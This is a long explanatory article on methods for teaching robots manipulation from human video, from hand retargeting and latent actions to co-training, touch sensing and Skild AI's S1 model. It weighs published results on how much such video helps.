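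Video can't show how hard a person grips a steel handle, because the handle hardly gives and the fingertips stay 3 cm apart whether the grip is gentle or hard. The pictures also look the same whether the kettle is empty or full. If friction alone carries the weight and the friction coefficient is 0.5, each jaw needs about 8 newtons to hold an empty kettle of 0.8 kg, and about 20 newtons for a full one of 2 kg. The second rule would barely lift the empty kettle and would drop the full one. Teleoperation can capture some of the missing information by accident, because when an operator squeezes, the commanded opening is smaller than the actual one, and the recording contains both.

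For a robot hand with several fingers, software typically looks for the joint angles q that minimise

Σ_i ‖x_i(q) − h_i‖²

within the limits of the joints. Here h_i is the position of the person's fingertip i, and x_i(q) is where the matching robot fingertip would be. Fingertip positions are often not enough. *FSAG* (2026) argues that they can guide a two-jaw gripper but leave too much open for a hand with many joints, and uses human demonstrations to learn which parts of an object each finger can touch. Other methods try to preserve the contacts between hand and object, or run the movement through a physics simulator and correct it until it works there. These corrections help, but as Wang and colleagues note, they still depend on the estimated contacts and the simulator's physics being right.

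The video frames still show a person. A method called Phantom erases the human arm from each frame and draws in a robot arm that follows the retargeted path, so the images match the actions. According to Wang and colleagues, Phantom and a newer system, EgoEngine, have controlled robots without any robot demonstrations in the settings their developers tested. The editing can introduce errors where accuracy matters most, because filling in the space behind a hand may change the shape of the handle it was holding.

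Skild's founders worked on robots that imitate people before they started the company. *Human-to-Robot Imitation in the Wild* (Bahl, Gupta and Pathak, 2022) presented WHIRL, a method that taught a small, one-armed mobile robot to open drawers, doors and dishwashers. A depth camera filmed a person doing the task. Software then extracted the hand's position at the beginning, middle and end of contact, the angle of the wrist, and when to open or close the gripper.

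Copying these positions directly worked in about 43 percent of attempts with drawers and 40 percent with doors. The robot then practised by trying variations on the movement. After each round, software compared the robot's videos with the person's and kept the ten best attempts to guide the next round. Two rounds of practice raised success to 83 percent for drawers and 92 percent for doors.

Before comparing the videos, the software erased both the person and the robot so that only the effect on the drawer or door counted. Without this step, success after practice was just 47 percent for drawers and 53 percent for doors, probably because the comparison rewarded attempts for how the arm looked instead of what it achieved.

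WHIRL shows that a rough copy can be a useful starting point for practice. It provides little evidence about learning from internet video, because the robot's own depth camera recorded the demonstrations, usually three per task. Even with this setup, when the robot placed objects on shelves, an error of a couple of centimetres was often enough to make it hit a shelf and get stuck.

### Learning where people touch things

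A robot may not need the whole path of the hand. Most of the reach towards a kettle is easy to plan once the robot knows where the handle is, and the useful information is where to take hold and which way to move next. Roboticists call such possibilities for action affordances. Bahl, Mendonca and colleagues (2023), in *Affordances from Human Videos as a Versatile Representation for Robotics*, extracted them from egocentric video with a method called VRB. Pathak is one of the authors. The extraction has four steps:

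1. A detector marks the hand and the object in each frame and finds the first frame in which they touch.
2. Points at the edge of the hand that overlap the object become the contact points.
3. The hand's path over the following frames becomes the movement after contact, once software has corrected for the motion of the head.
4. Software transfers the points and the path to an earlier frame, from before the hand came into view.

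A network then learns to predict the contact points and the path from the picture without a person in it, because the robot will see a kettle with no hand on it. The network proposes several contact points, since people pick up the same object in different ways. The robot's depth camera turns a chosen point into a position in space. The gripper goes there, closes, and follows the predicted path.

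VRB doesn't predict how much force to use or how to turn the gripper, so the robot has to try different angles. A point under a handle that suits four curled fingers may also be useless to a two-jaw gripper.

In the main test, robots gathered 30 to 150 attempts per task by following VRB's suggestions, and the researchers then used these recordings to train or select movements. Success over eight tasks averaged 57 percent, compared with 25 percent for the best competing method. That method predicted only contact points, so the researchers gave it random directions to move after contact. With behaviour cloning, the VRB robots succeeded nine times in ten with doors and drawers, but only one time in ten with a knife and two in ten with a lid. This may be because a drawer slides in only one direction and can be opened with a sloppy grip.

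Bahl and colleagues write in their abstract that they use "internet videos of human behavior", but their method section describes egocentric datasets. The difference matters for Skild's pitch because internet video is harder to learn from, and it is the kind that exists in the quantities Skild is talking about.

### Inferring actions from changes between frames

Hand tracking and affordances both depend on a person deciding in advance what to extract. Latent-action methods leave that decision to the training. Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, developed an early version in simulated environments. One network looks at a frame o and a later frame o′ and compresses the change between them into a short code z. Another network receives only o and z and has to rebuild the later frame:

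z = IDM(o, o′)

ô′ = FDM(o, z)

Training minimizes ‖o′ − ô′‖². IDM stands for inverse dynamics model, because it works backwards from a change to its cause. FDM stands for forward dynamics model. The code is too short to hold the whole image, so ideally it holds something like "the hand moved towards the handle".

*Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (2024) applies the idea to robots with a method called LAPA. The trained IDM labels every frame of a video with a code. A vision-language model then learns to predict the code from the frame and an instruction such as "pick up the kettle". Finally, developers replace the layer that outputs codes with one that outputs robot actions, and train it on robot recordings. The survey *From Video to Control* (2026) notes that the robot does not explicitly use the codes when it operates.

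The method needs no hand tracking, but the training target does not require the change to come from the hand. With the camera from the kettle example, turning the head by one degree shifts nearly the whole picture by about ten pixels, while the hand may fill only 5 percent of the picture. A code that describes the head's movement can therefore reduce the error more than one that describes the hand's. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* that codes learned from egocentric video tend to describe camera motion.

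They also prove, for a simplified linear model, that minimising this error makes the code carry irrelevant information about the later frame. To test a real LAPA model, they used recordings in which Ji and colleagues had pasted different robot arms into the same movement. They gave the IDM a frame with one arm and a later frame with another. The FDM's output looked like the frame with the other arm. If the code had described only the movement, the output would have shown the original arm in its new position. The code had therefore carried over part of the later picture, which left less room for the action.

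Lee and colleagues explain why several known remedies work: supplying some true action labels, using views from several cameras, or adding text that draws attention to the task. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, a 2025 study of simulated control tasks, a small number of true labels improved the results considerably. Without them, simpler methods did better than Schmidt and Jiang's. *Co-World Model for Human-Video-to-Robot Transfer via Co-Constructed Shared Latent Dynamics* (2026) uses paired human and robot videos to tie the code to what happens to the object. A person and a robot lifting the kettle should then get similar codes, however different their arms look.

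Latent actions can apparently still be useful when there is enough footage. In *LAPT-Scale* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), success on a real robot rose from 63.3 to 85.0 percent as the labelled egocentric video grew from 1,000 to 5,000 hours. *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026) compares 41 design choices and finds that fine-tuning a vision-language model on latent actions gives robot training a better starting point. In both studies, latent actions help before training on robot data but don't replace it.

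### Predicting the next few seconds of video

A network can also learn from human video by predicting the next frames. For example, it might receive a picture of a hand near a kettle, perhaps with an instruction, and have to generate the frames that follow. To do this well, it has to learn that a kettle rises with the hand holding it and that a door swings on its hinges. These regularities also hold when a robot moves the objects.

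Turning these predictions into actions requires robot data. In GR-1, one of the systems that Wang and colleagues describe, the network first learned to predict egocentric video, then trained on robot recordings to predict future images and robot actions together. Developers can also use robot data to train a separate inverse dynamics model, which takes two frames and outputs the movement that leads from one to the other. If the video network predicts the kettle rising, the inverse dynamics model outputs the movements that would lift it. V-JEPA 2 instead uses predictions to compare the likely results of several possible actions before the robot carries one out.

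*PointWAM* (2026) predicts the 3D paths of points on the hand and in the scene instead of predicting every pixel, which is wasteful if the robot only needs to know how things will move. Its forecaster was trained on human and robot demonstrations, including 1.15 million human episodes. The part that converts the predicted paths into commands was trained on robot data alone. Several other systems use video prediction during training but don't generate video when the robot is working.

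A predicted video can look right and still be useless as a plan. It might show the robot's jaws closing around a kettle's handle and lifting it when the real grip would slip, or show a twist of the wrist that only a person can make. *AffordanceWAM* (2026) also trains the network to mark the parts of the scene relevant to the task, to help focus the prediction on them. This may help the robot choose where to grip, but it doesn't supply the information about force that video lacks.

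### Training on people and robots together

A network can also train on human and robot recordings together, using a common format. For the kettle, each recording might become the path of the wrist or gripper relative to the camera, plus how wide the hand or gripper is open in centimetres. The network could then learn from the human recordings how kettles vary, and from the robot recordings how the robot's arm behaves.

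Small choices about data format affect what a network can learn from human video. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) converts the hand's shape into a gripper opening, where earlier work used a placeholder, so the network can also learn from human video when to close the gripper. Human and robot movements still differ in speed and style, so each has its own output layers, and only the robot's are used after training.

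A common format doesn't guarantee that the network treats the two alike. It can easily tell a bare arm from a metal one, and might learn separate behaviours for them, in which case the human video would do little for the robot. *ImMimic* (2025) fills the space between them artificially. It matches moments in a human demonstration with similar moments in a robot's and trains on blends of the two. With a blending factor λ between 0 and 1, the action is

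a = λ × a_human + (1 − λ) × a_robot

and the method blends the visual features in the same way. If the hand is 12 cm above the handle and the gripper 8 cm, an even blend gives 10 cm.

The same number can have different effects on a human hand and a robot gripper, even when the network treats it the same way for both. At an opening of 3 cm, a soft hand that curls around a handle holds it securely, but two hard jaws may not hold it at all. Including robot recordings in the same training run at least makes it possible for the network to learn this difference.

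### What Skild has disclosed

In its January 2026 post, Skild AI calls bridging embodiments "a core capability of our model" but doesn't explain which of these methods it uses. NVIDIA's customer page about Skild gives slightly more detail, mentioning techniques to "extract affordances" from online videos by "treating humans as biological robots".

That fits the founders' history, since Skild AI's July 2025 post cites the WHIRL and VRB papers as its team's earlier work on using internet videos. But NVIDIA's page is marketing, and "affordances" could mean anything from VRB's contact points to a general sense of how people use objects. Skild doesn't say in its two posts whether the model tracks hands, infers latent actions or predicts video, or how much of the footage is egocentric.

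Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers who convert human video into robot data report the share of usable movements, the cost of conversion, and any calibration or robot data they needed. Of these, Skild gives only the one-hour limit on robot data in its January post. Its method may have changed by the time it released S1.

### The objection from touch

Skild AI argues in the January post that people learn to make tea by watching, not by hearing exactly how much force to apply to a kettle. This is true, but a robot that learns only from video lacks both a person's years of experience lifting things and the ability to feel the kettle's weight as soon as it is picked up.

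Rodney Brooks, who led a research group at MIT and founded Rethink Robotics, makes a thorough case against learning dexterity from vision alone in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025). He criticizes the humanoid makers Figure and Tesla. Figure had announced that it would teach its robots new skills with first-person video of people, and Tesla reportedly had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded shirts and picked things up. Brooks doesn't discuss Skild, but much of his argument would apply to any company that relies on human video.

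Brooks argues that a larger dataset of videos won't help if the videos leave out what the hand was responding to. Supporters of the video approach often point to speech recognition, image labelling and language models, where training on huge datasets beat hand-built methods. Brooks replies that the data in those fields was already in a good form. Engineers had spent decades working out how to record and transmit sound and pictures so that people could still understand them, and writing did the same for language, but nobody has an equivalent technology for touch.

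He then shows how much they leave out. A human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors in its hairless skin, including around 1,000 at each fingertip. They detect pressure, vibration, stretching and when an object begins to slip. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she drops and fumbles matches and takes about four times as long.

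The demonstration supports a weaker conclusion than the one Brooks draws. The woman still lit the match, using sight and the remaining sensation in her hand and muscles. For some jobs, a robot that takes four times as long would still be useful. But she had learned to handle matches with working fingertips, so her success doesn't show that anyone could learn the skill without them.

How much touch matters also depends on the task. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who observes that folding towels and T-shirts needs little force at the wrist, allows errors of 1 to 3 cm, and lets the operator see whether the grip is good. Success at folding shirts is therefore weak evidence that a robot can screw on a lid or plug in a cable. Brooks concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away, based on both the argument about touch and his experience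 of how slowly robots reach the market.

One reply is to add robot data, as almost every method described above does at some stage. Brooks's objection is strongest against training on video alone, and Skild also uses teleoperation and simulation, where the computer calculates contact forces. But robot data solves the problem only if there is enough of it and it records something about force. Brooks complains that teleoperators usually feel little or nothing of what the robot is touching, so their demonstrations may contain little skilled use of force.

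Researchers can also measure touch while a person does the task. Brooks praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which the person's hand sits in a glove-like frame with a robot hand attached about 10 cm away. The robot's fingers copy the person's, and the person feels resistance at the joints while touch sensors in the robot's fingers record the contact. The recorded movements and touch readings therefore already fit the robot. But someone has to wear the device to make each recording, so this method loses the main advantage of video, which is that millions of hours of it are already online.

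The cheapest answer is to get force information from motors that robots already have. *FACTR 2* (Oh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which Pathak co-wrote, does this for arms without force sensors. The torque of a motor, τ_m, is roughly proportional to its current. Part of that torque moves the arm itself, and the rest comes from pushing against something:

τ_ext = τ_m − τ_f

The hard part is calculating τ_f, the torque the arm would need for the same movement in empty space, because friction and play in the gears are difficult to model. The researchers recorded ten minutes of an arm moving without touching anything and trained a network to predict τ_f from the last half-second of movement. Training took one minute. On a Franka arm in contact with a person, the estimate differed from that of the arm's built-in sensors by an average of 0.55 newton-metres per joint. At a joint 30 cm from the gripper,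 that is a force of about 2 newtons, or the weight of a smartphone.

The estimates serve two purposes. The policy receives them as an extra input, and during training they identify the second before each contact, which the policy then practises up to five times as often. The team tested this on pairs of Piper arms costing about $2,500 each, with 250 demonstrations and 20 test runs per task. These are the scores for fitting belts around pulleys and for putting away a screwdriver and closing its case:

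| Policy | Belts | Screwdriver |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and joint positions only | 0.150 | 0.463 |
| Extra practice before contact | 0.213 | 0.575 |
| Force estimate | 0.431 | 0.525 |
| Force estimate and extra practice | 0.767 | 0.805 |

The paper calls these numbers success rates in one place, but they are probably the share of stages completed, because the same values appear elsewhere in a comparison of task progress.

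Brooks is right that force information helps, at least for fitting belts. The experiment also suggests that far fewer than 17,000 receptors are enough to make a difference. The gain from practising the moments before contact is more encouraging for video, because a camera can show the belt being lined up with the pulley. For screwing on a cap, however, the best results came from extra practice during contact as well, and policies that received the raw motor current often kept turning after the cap was tight.

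A policy given force data may still ignore it and rely too heavily on camera images, so the original *FACTR* (2025) blurred the images early in training. A model that has already trained on enormous amounts of video might be especially prone to ignoring force data.

*FACTR 2* used demonstrations from the robot and no human video, so it can't show whether a short period of robot training with force sensing would fill the gap that video leaves. The method also wouldn't determine how hard to hold the kettle, because when two jaws squeeze a handle, their forces cancel out and barely register at the arm's joints. The arm could measure the kettle's weight as it lifts, but measuring the grip force would take a reading from the gripper's own motor or sensors in its fingertips.

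## How much human video has been shown to help robots

In its January post, Skild AI credited its model's new skills to human video plus less than an hour of robot data. It doesn't appear to have published a test that separates the effects of the two.

An hour is long enough for about 60 demonstrations, if each takes 30 seconds and resetting the scene takes another 30. Even if none of them shows the task from the video, they could teach the model how the gripper responds to commands, what the arm looks like on camera and how hard to squeeze. The model might also have managed some of the tasks before any fine-tuning.

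To isolate the video's share, Skild could fine-tune two copies of the model on the same robot data, add the video to only one, and test both on the same robot. Both copies should go through the robot data equally often, because mixing in video can otherwise leave less training time for it. With S for the success rate, the video's contribution is

gain = S(robot data + video) − S(robot data)

*Hand2Robot* (2026) includes this comparison for three tasks: placing a vase, opening a box and inserting toast.

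| Robot demonstrations per task | Human demonstrations per task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 8.3% |
| 20 | 0 | 48.3% |
| 20 | 50 | 55.0% |
| 20 | 100 | 80.0% |
| 40 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 60 | 0 | 81.7% |

Adding 100 human demonstrations to 20 robot ones raised success by 31.7 percentage points, about as much as adding 40 more robot demonstrations. (Judging by the percentages, each task probably had 20 trials, so the small gain from 50 human demonstrations could be luck.) But with human demonstrations alone, the robot achieved very little. If Skild's hour of robot data consists of demonstrations of the task, that data could account for most of Skild's result.

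### Four household tasks with and without video

Physical Intelligence ran this kind of control on π0.5, a model already trained on a great deal of robot data. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes two versions fine-tuned for robots with ARX arms. One was trained on teleoperated recordings of the most similar task the researchers had, and the other on an equal mixture of those recordings and human video. People wearing cameras on their heads and wrists recorded 14 hours of video in total, with five hours of egg sorting and three hours of each of the other tasks.

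Each test included something that only the human recordings had covered:

| Task | Covered only by human recordings | Robot data only | Robot and human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a spice rack | this kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | this bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The spice rack and dresser figures are the share of attempts that succeeded completely, while the table and egg figures are the share of items that ended up in the right place. The researchers ran only 20 to 40 attempts per experiment, so the size of each gain is uncertain, but all four results improved with the video. The video's contribution is especially clear in the egg task, where the version without it could pick up eggs and put them in cartons but chose the carton more or less at random.

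How much human video helped depended on how varied the model's pretraining had been. The researchers repeated the comparison with models pretrained on between 0 and 100 percent of the variety of tasks and scenes in their robot data. At 0 and 25 percent, human video didn't help. On the dresser task, it still didn't help at 50 percent and may have made the robot worse. Clear gains appeared at 75 percent and above, and they were largest when the pretraining also included other types of robot. As pretraining became more varied, the network's internal signals for human and robot recordings overlapped more, which may explain why it could apply what it learned from human video to robots.

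This supports Skild's idea of starting from a broadly trained model. But the pretraining relied on a very large collection of teleoperated recordings, the kind of data Skild wants to depend on less, so the experiment can't show whether simulation and internet video would prepare a model equally well.

The human recordings were also much easier to learn from than YouTube videos, because the people repeated each task in the style of robot demonstrations and kept their hands in view. The researchers didn't try to estimate how far a person's hand was open, so the model learned when to close the gripper from robot data alone.

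They also compared human recordings with a similar amount of data from the target robot doing the new task. Both were about equally useful for the eggs and the dresser. For clearing the table, the robot's own data gave 65 percent and the human recordings gave 25 percent.

### From 1,000 to 20,000 hours

Fourteen hours is far less video than Skild has in mind. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of egocentric video before training it on any robot data. The footage came from homes, shops, workshops and factories, and software had estimated the hand movements in most of it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model for a Galaxea R1 Pro, a two-armed robot whose hands have 22 joints each.

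The five test tasks were unusually delicate: rolling up a shirt, separating one card from a deck, picking up fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe. The robot received 100 teleoperated demonstrations for each task except the shirt, which had 20. Pretraining on human video improved average task completion by more than 55 percent over a model without it.

The gain also grew with the amount of video. The average completion score, which gives credit for partial success, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000. The model's error in predicting hand movements in new human videos fell steadily too, and Zheng and colleagues fitted it with

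L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The formula makes sense if D is measured in thousands of hours of video. The paper defines D as hours, but the formula would then give a negative error at 20,000 hours, which is impossible for an average of squares. With D in thousands of hours, the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the amount of video lowers it by about 0.002.

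The trend is based on five dataset sizes. Larger datasets usually include more kinds of scenes and tasks, so the trend doesn't separate the effect of quantity from that of variety. The baseline is also fairly weak. The comparison shows that 20,000 hours of human video are better than no pretraining on movement, but not how they compare with pretraining on data from other robots.

Another experiment in *EgoScale* is probably the closest published match to Skild's claim. After training the model on a large collection of human video, Zheng and colleagues trained it on 50 hours of human recordings and four hours of robot recordings with matching cameras and tabletops. It then folded shirts successfully in 88 percent of attempts after one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. It unscrewed water bottles in 55 percent of attempts, with one robot demonstration and 100 human ones per bottle. Models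 trained without the large video collection or without the matched recordings failed. A robot can therefore learn a new task with very little robot data for that task, but this one first needed four hours of general robot data, and the human demonstrations were made to match its set-up.

NVIDIA has since used far more video. NVIDIA (2026) trained GR00T N1.7, an open robot model released in April, on more than 20,000 hours. It introduced GR00T 2 on 9 November, as Docca announced in *Practice Makes Precise* (2026). According to 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article for the Chinese outlet Huxiu, GR00T 2 trained on:

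- about 403,000 hours of egocentric human video
- 23,500 hours of robot teleoperation
- 10,000 hours of people using handheld grippers

NVIDIA has released 100,000 hours of egocentric video. In its own comparison, average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50 to 70 percent with more human video in training. This result fits the trend in *EgoScale*, at a scale closer to what Skild aims for.

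Most of GR00T 2's other results don't isolate the effect of human video. On 50 tasks new to the robot, the model succeeded in 40 percent of attempts with no demonstrations and 95 percent with five per task. But it had also learned from 23,500 hours of teleoperation, which may have contributed as much as the video.

### Smaller gains when robot data is plentiful

Human video helps a robot less when it already has many demonstrations of its own. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (Li, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 28 hours of usable footage from 532 cooking videos. The people in the videos cooked naturally, without imitating a robot or performing the test tasks. A robot arm then attempted six tasks, including stacking, pouring and handling a book, with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds.

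With 150 robot demonstrations per task, adding the cooking videos raised average success from 12.0 to 41.7 percent. With 250, it rose from 32.5 to 53.6 percent, the same average as 500 demonstrations without the videos. Adding the videos to 500 demonstrations raised it to 66.1 percent.

These gains depended heavily on the method. Li and colleagues' design gave human and robot movements separate input and output layers. When they used three designs more standard than theirs with 150 demonstrations, success was between 14.7 and 17.5 percent, hardly better than without video. Video also did not help in a separate test with a spatula, where objects appeared at very different sizes in the human and robot pictures. Success was 25.0 percent with the video and 26.2 percent without it.

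Hand tracking was another weak point. Li and colleagues had footage from five or six cameras, which let them calculate hand positions accurately. When they used estimates from the head camera alone, as most internet video would require, the success rate fell from 41.5 to 24.7 percent. The estimated joints were off by an average of 18.6 centimetres, mostly because the tracker put the hand in the wrong place. It got the hand's shape roughly right, and the average error was 1.6 centimetres once software had lined up the estimated hand with the one calculated from several cameras.

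Studies with more robot data have mostly found gains of a few percentage points. In *Nexus-VLA* (2026), adding 21,446 human demonstrations raised the success rate in simulated kitchens by 3.58 points, to 80.50 percent. In *Human-to-Robot Transfer via Bridging Representation and Action Space in VLAs* (2026), a real RB-Y1 robot turned parcels the right way up in 72 percent of attempts after training on both human and robot data, compared with 64 percent after training on robot data alone.

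In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the robot data fixed at about 350 hours and increased the human data from 1 percent of their collection to all 1,853 hours. They tested a vision-language-action model and a world-action model, which also learns to predict future video. Success in simulated kitchens rose from 38.3 to 43.8 percent for one model and from 39.6 to 45.4 percent for the other. With 240 trials each, either gain could be due to chance, though it's encouraging that both models improved.

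### How much robot data video can replace

Human video can often replace some of the robot data, but rarely all of it. In *DexRoam* (2026), a robot trained on 25 robot demonstrations plus human data did at least as well on three tasks as one trained on 50 robot demonstrations alone. Without any robot demonstrations, it never completed a task.

In *Ego4WAM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how few robot demonstrations are enough when human demonstrations are also available. They trained a policy to fold cloth with a pair of Piper arms, using 500 human demonstrations and varying numbers of robot demonstrations. With 100 robot demonstrations, the arms succeeded in 80 percent of attempts in familiar conditions, 60 percent with new cloths and 80 percent in new scenes. With 20, the policy no longer worked.

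With the same 20 demonstrations, extra training on a wide range of other tasks brought success back to 80, 80 and 60 percent. Most of the extra data was human video, but it also included about 90 hours of robot recordings, some of towel folding. The towels and scenes differed from those in the test, but robot recordings of such a similar task may explain part of the recovery.

In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) made the stronger claim that human video can be better than robot data for pretraining. They pretrained one model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot data, then trained both on 1,500 robot demonstrations covering 15 tasks. The models predicted robot movements about equally well on those tasks, with errors of 0.0067 after human video and 0.0071 after robot data. On 25 new tasks, the model pretrained on human video had the lower error, 0.0204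 compared with 0.0254. Adding more human video kept reducing the error on the new tasks, while adding more robot data made almost no difference.

The likely reason is that the human videos covered far more places, objects and actions. People also work faster. One hundred hours of human video contained about 45,000 separate movements, compared with 8,000 in the robot data.

But this comparison measured only prediction error. Ma and colleagues also tested a real robot, which succeeded in 92.5 percent of attempts with familiar objects and 90 percent with new ones after human pretraining. A model with no pretraining on either people or robots succeeded in 40 and 0 percent. The abstract is easy to misread because it gives the resulting gains of 52.5 and 90 points in a sentence about equal amounts of pretraining data. These trials don't show whether a robot pretrained on other robots would have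 done worse.

*HumanEgo* (2026) is the clearest exception to the rule that a robot needs some data of its own. A policy trained on 30 minutes of human video served bread successfully in 95 percent of attempts, compared with 65 percent for the same policy trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation. This is only one task, and *DexRoam* and *Hand2Robot* found the opposite, so it would be unwise to expect the same result elsewhere.

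Human data also compares better when measured by hours instead of demonstrations, because people usually finish a task faster than a teleoperated robot. *EgoHumanoid-V2* (2026) reports both measures for a humanoid. The robot scored 53.3 percent at pulling a curtain after 200 human demonstrations, slightly below the 56.7 percent it scored after 50 robot demonstrations. The 200 human demonstrations took 27 percent less labour than the 50 robot ones, partly because recording the robot required two people. A company could reasonably choose human video for its lower cost even if the robot learns less from each demonstration.

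### New objects and new rooms

The evidence is strongest for unfamiliar objects and surroundings. Sun and colleagues trained robot arms on 300 robot demonstrations of putting objects in a basket. The arms succeeded 60 percent of the time in familiar conditions, 10 percent with new objects and 0 percent in new scenes. Human demonstrations with the new objects raised the success rate with those objects from 10 to 60 percent. Human demonstrations in the new scenes raised the rate there from 0 to only 20 percent, although the robot got noticeably further through the task.

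*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) found a similar pattern on a much larger scale, using the RoboTwin benchmark. Increasing the robot data from 8,475 to 14,618 hours left success in randomized scenes at about 71 percent. Adding 45,938 hours of human video raised it to 74.4 percent. In the plain scenes used for fine-tuning, the model already succeeded nearly 90 percent of the time, and the video didn't help.

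So video seems to help most with conditions that the robot data leaves out. But the gain is modest for 45,938 hours, and in the basket experiment, 100 human demonstrations with exactly the right objects produced a much larger one. For a customer with one warehouse, a day of filming there may help more than a vast general collection.

The variety of a general collection matters as well as its size. Li and colleagues got 41.5 percent success from their 28 hours of natural cooking video and 19.4 percent from 145 hours of EgoDex, which shows people at tables in a limited range of settings. When Sun and colleagues expanded their video from 500 to 6,000 kinds of task, the scores for generalization and long tasks improved, but the score for precise tasks fell. For the same total hours, more footage of the 500 most common tasks was often better than footage of more kinds of task.

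### New movements

Human video has helped less consistently with new movements, particularly those of the fingers. Yuan and colleagues measured the parts of a movement separately. As human data grew from 1 to 100 percent, the error in predicting the path of the robot's wrist fell by 10 to 20 percent, but errors in wrist rotation and fingertip position did not consistently fall. They suspect that mistakes in hand tracking obscure such small movements, and that robot fingers need different corrections from human ones during contact.

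Experiments with humanoids have had similar results. In *VioLA* (2026), a humanoid followed instructions such as walking to a couch or squatting in all 30 trials after training on human and robot data. It succeeded in 24 with robot data alone and 12 with human data alone. In a task that involved picking up a shampoo bottle, it learned body movements from the human data that the robot-only version lacked, but the robot-only version grasped the bottle better.

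In *EgoHumanoid* (2026), the best mix of human and robot data also depended on how delicate the task was. Delivering a pillow, which needs only a rough grasp, went best with twice as much human data as robot data in each training step, while moving a toy went best with the reverse ratio.

The *EgoScale* results are more favourable to finger data: pretraining on finger movements gave better results than pretraining on wrist movements alone, especially for tongs and cards. Without finger data, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Zheng and colleagues used more than ten times as much video as Yuan and colleagues, and measured success after fine-tuning on robot demonstrations. Pretraining on finger data may therefore help even when it doesn't directly improve predictions of the robot's own fingers.

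Li and colleagues also found signs that their cooking videos taught movement as well as recognition. On five of their six tasks, the robot trained without video always reached the object, and when it failed, it was off by a few centimetres. In the test settings they examined, it succeeded in 29.2 percent of attempts, compared with 82.8 percent with video. They had chosen settings where video made a clear difference, so the size of the gain isn't typical. For pouring, the most complicated task, the robot trained without video often failed to reach the object, and they couldn't tell whether the videos had taught any movement.

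Training a model to predict video without hand-movement labels may avoid some of the tracking problems. Sun and colleagues tested their model on precise tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark. Its success rate was 1.25 percent with no human video, 3.00 percent after training on 12,000 hours with estimated hand movements, and 16.25 percent after learning only to predict 15,000 hours of video. The highest rate is still low, and the amounts of data and training differed, but the large gap suggests that poor hand labels can keep a model from learning much of what a video contains.

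GR00T 2 provides a more practical example, a chemistry task in which a robot lined a funnel with filter paper and wetted it. The robot had human demonstrations of the task but no teleoperated ones, and it succeeded in 65 percent of attempts. It still needed general movement data from its own body.

### Robots less like people

Human video has helped robots with two-jaw grippers in several of these studies, even though such grippers are quite different from hands. But the robots' arms were usually in a roughly human position, with a camera near where a person's head would be. This makes it easier to translate the path of a wrist into the path of a gripper.

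In *EgoScale*, researchers prepared human data for a hand with 22 joints, then tested whether it helped Unitree's G1 humanoid, which has shorter arms and a three-fingered hand with seven joints. They also trained the model on some recordings from the G1. On two tasks, putting a pen in a bin and plates in a rack, success was more than 30 points higher than for a model with the same G1 data but no human pretraining. A separate controller moved the robot's legs, so the gain concerns only the arms and hands.

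Skild's January post gives a quadruped as an example of a body very different from a human hand. Human2LocoMan used human data to pretrain a quadruped to handle objects, so learning from humans can extend beyond humanoids and ordinary arms. But a quadruped handling an object still uses some part of its body as a hand. Human video would probably help much less with a four-legged gait, because human movement has no obvious equivalent.

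## Learning a task from one video shown as a prompt

In the experiments described so far, researchers used human video to train a network's weights, and a new task usually required more training. Skild's January method worked the same way. RoboHorizon's *Skild AI Teaches Robots to Cook by Making Them Watch YouTube* (2026) reports that a robot arm trained with this method scrambled eggs. To teach the arm another dish, Skild would have had to fine-tune the model again.

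On 25 August 2026 Skild announced S1, a model that receives the video as part of its input, or prompt. With o_t for the robot's sensor readings and a_t for its next movement, the two methods are:

January: a_t = π_θ′(o_t)

S1: a_t = π_θ(o_t, v)

Here θ′ is the weights after fine-tuning for the new task, θ is the weights after general pretraining, and v is the video. To give S1 another task, an operator changes v but not θ. LocoFormer also adapts with fixed weights, but it uses a record of its own movements to adapt to its body, while S1 uses the video to adapt to the task.

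Skild AI compares the shift from fine-tuning to prompting in robotics with the same shift in language models. Developers had to fine-tune BERT, a 2019 language model, for every new use, whereas GPT-3, from 2020, could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Skild says a moderately complex robot task still takes tens to hundreds of hours of recordings made where the robot will work. Citing *FACTR 2*, it adds that with that much data, a policy trained from scratch can do as well as a fine-tuned foundation model. It concludes that the main purpose of pretraining should be to let a robot learn from one or a few examples.

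### Training a model to use a demonstration

Skild pretrains S1 on recordings in which a demonstration is the only thing that tells the policy what the task is. It hasn't published the formula, but a simple version would take pairs of recordings of the same task and minimise

Σ_t ‖π_θ(o_t, v) − a_t‖²

where v is the demonstration and a_t the movement recorded in the other member of the pair. The demonstration can come from another room, another camera position or another body.

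Suppose v shows a person putting a red cup on a shelf to the left, and the robot's recording has a blue mug and a shelf to the right. A policy that copies the path of the hand will get a large error. To get a small error, a policy has to infer that the person wanted the cup on the shelf, that the mug corresponds to the cup, and whether the mug is on the shelf yet. Skild describes these as the demonstrator's intent, functional correspondences and task progress, none of which are labeled in the data.

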